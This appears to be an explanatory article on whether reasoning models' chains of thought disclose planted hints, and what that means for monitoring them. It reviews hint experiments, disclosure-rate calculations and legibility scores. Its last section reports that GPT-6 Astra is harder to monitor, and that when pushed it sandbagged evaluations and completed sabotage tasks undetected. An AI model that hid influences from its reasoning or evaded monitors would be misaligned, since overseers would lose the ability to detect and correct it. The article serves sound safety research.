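The overall disclosure rate was 69.7% by Claude's count and 82.6% by the other method. By Claude's count, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Newer models disclosed more than older ones in both families where Young could compare them. The rate rose from 74.8% for DeepSeek's R1 to 89.9% for V3.2-Speciale, and from 56.3% for Qwen's QwQ-32B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

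For the professor hint, the rate depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude did not find that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. Presumably the model often mentioned the professor and then argued for the option on other grounds. Such reasoning would fail a strict test of faithfulness but would still give ample evidence to a monitor looking for outside influence.

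The two methods ranked some models very differently, so the published figures don't support Young's statement that the relative rankings were stable. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh by Claude's judgement and first by the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third to ninth. Both methods put DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale near the top and Seed-1.6-Flash last, so the top and bottom places are more reliable than the order in between.

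### The 2025 result and four rates for R1

Young took the design from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. By Young's account, they planted six kinds of hint in MMLU and GPQA questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed it only 25% of the time, and R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

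R1 now has four published rates:

| Test | R1's disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, Claude's judgement | 74.8% |
| Young, phrase search and panel | 94.8% |

The second comes from Chua and Evans (2025). *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training disclosed the cue only 7% of the time. Young gives three possible reasons for the gap with Chen and colleagues' results. The first is that Young's hints were more explicit. For example, Young stated the grader hint in plain English, whereas Chen and colleagues embedded it in Python code. The hosted version of R1 may also have changed, and Claude may have applied a broader definition of acknowledgment.

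A single percentage for R1 therefore means little without a description of the test. Comparing R1 with the non-reasoning model is more useful because both took the same test.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working and gives it something to write about, while a correct hint does not.

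### A disclosure rate worked by hand

Suppose a model answers 20 questions with and without a hint. With the hint, 11 answers stay the same, one changes to a non-hinted option, and eight change to the hinted option. The reasoning discloses the hint in three of those eight cases, so the disclosure rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

One answer changed to an option the hint didn't suggest, so some answers may change for reasons unrelated to the hint. If one of the five undisclosed changes was also a coincidence, the hint influenced only seven answers and the disclosure rate should be 3/7, or about 43%.

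The choice of denominator can matter more. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of closed models on medical questions, defines its acknowledgment rate as the share of explanations that mention the hint, whether or not the answer changed. If the model also mentions the hint in nine of the 12 cases where it did not switch to the hinted option, perhaps to reject it, the acknowledgment rate is 12/20, or 60%, for the same outputs.

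### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not the answer

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the two spans separately for words associated with each hint. The table covers 10,506 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

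The difference was largest for models such as gpt-oss-120b, which mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning spans but in none of its 819 answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young calls this pattern suppression and compares it to models behaving differently when they think nobody is watching.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and there is no particular reason for a short reply to discuss the hint. The word search probably also exaggerates how often the reasoning discloses hints, because its list included common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in a reasoning span of several thousand tokens. But the search also misses paraphrases.

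The difference is still too large to dismiss, and it matters for anyone who can't see the reasoning. Someone who read only gpt-oss-120b's final answers would have found no sign of the hints, and a closed model's summary might leave them out too.

### What a low disclosure rate does not show

A model can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any explanation in words leaves something out because it compresses a vast computation.

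In hint experiments on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the reasoning chains influenced by a hint failed to disclose it. Replacing each of these chains with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the models had been using the text even though it didn't mention the hint.

They also asked whether the hint's influence had passed through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it. Let $c_h$ be the reasoning it writes when the question includes the hint, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer. The effect through the reasoning is

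$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

To measure the hint's effect through the reasoning, the software removes the hint from the question but keeps the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. With the professor hint, this effect was significant for all three models on all three sets of questions. The hint changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer, without any mention of the professor. For Qwen3-32B, however, reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

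In a third test, Zaman and Srivastava adapted pass@k to estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ responses influenced by a hint would disclose it. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. They take the increase with $k$ as evidence that the model often omits the hint for lack of space. But a model that discloses the hint in only 13% of its responses would also reach 89%, because $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. A monitor usually has only one response to read, so it would have a 13% chance of seeing the hint disclosed.

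The tests for disclosure also rely on a poor judge. Only 36% of the chains it labelled as disclosing the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the chains that disclosed it. The researchers' conclusions held when they restricted the first test to chains with no hint words.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a chain of thought can contribute to a model's answer even if it never mentions the hint. But such a chain is little help to a reader who needs to know whether the hint affected the answer. For example, if a model recommends a medicine because the prompt contained an advertisement, its chain of thought could present a sound medical argument and still omit the advertisement's influence.

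A low disclosure rate also doesn't show that the model is concealing anything on purpose. The experiments establish only that the hint changed the answer and that the text doesn't mention the hint. They also use planted hints and multiple-choice questions, so their rates don't apply directly to ordinary requests, where there may be no comparable hint or many subtler influences.

### Partly faithful reasoning as evidence

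Monitoring can still be useful despite Chen and colleagues' discouraging results, because a monitor doesn't need a complete account of what shaped the answer. Young credits METR, which evaluates AI models, with the argument that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful.

The absence of a disclosure is weaker evidence that a hint had no influence when the disclosure rate is low. Suppose a hint determines the answer in 30% of cases, and the reasoning says so in 70% of those and never otherwise. A reader who finds such a statement can be certain of the influence. If there isn't one, the probability that the hint determined the answer falls from 30% to about 11%. With a disclosure rate of 25%, it falls only to about 24%, though a reader who does find a disclosure can still be certain.

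Hint experiments may also be an unusually hard test for monitoring, because a model can adopt a suggested option without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work by several of them showing that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, the chain of thought is a necessary part of the computation. A model that needs to write down intermediate results will usually reveal something about what it is doing.

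Their own scores cover correct answers to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, AIME and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles). Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

In the triangle example, a chain containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 2 out of 4 for coverage because it omits the theorem and the sum of the squares. So an average above 95% means the models rarely left out much. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader gave similar results, except that Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%.

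These results are encouraging for hard tasks, but they don't establish that the reasoning is faithful. Coverage shows that a person could reach the answer from the text, but the model may have reached it another way. For example, a chain could contain a complete solution and still omit a hint that led the model to it. Emmons and colleagues describe the scores as a measure of how monitorable models are by default, when they aren't trying to evade a monitor. They recommend separate tests for models that are trying to evade one, and advise against using the scores as a training target.

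The researchers included only correct answers because hard problems can confuse a model and lower the quality of its reasoning. This makes the scores a cleaner measure of transparency, but a monitor in actual use also has to read the confused reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra and the state of monitorability

The models in those tests date from 2025 or early 2026, and the most prominent newer evidence is less reassuring. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

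OpenAI calls the decrease in Astra's monitorability "substantial" in the system card, its longer technical report, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also reports there that the decrease holds for most output lengths, so Astra writing less doesn't fully explain it.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, which explains that OpenAI tested Astra both with and without incentives to evade its monitors. When OpenAI pushed it to evade them, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. That qualification applies less to the general decline, which also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

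OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. So far, the problem appears to be what Astra leaves out. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its steps.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is compatible with lower monitorability, since a model can misbehave less often and still leave less evidence when it does. But if the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, lower monitorability could explain some of the drop in flags. Evidence from the model's actions alone would be more convincing.

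A change in architecture could also move more of the reasoning out of the text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra. A looped Transformer passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes each token. If models do more of their reasoning this way, they may no longer need to write out every step, even for hard tasks.

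Several of the experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research, but that the results also show the need for ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.
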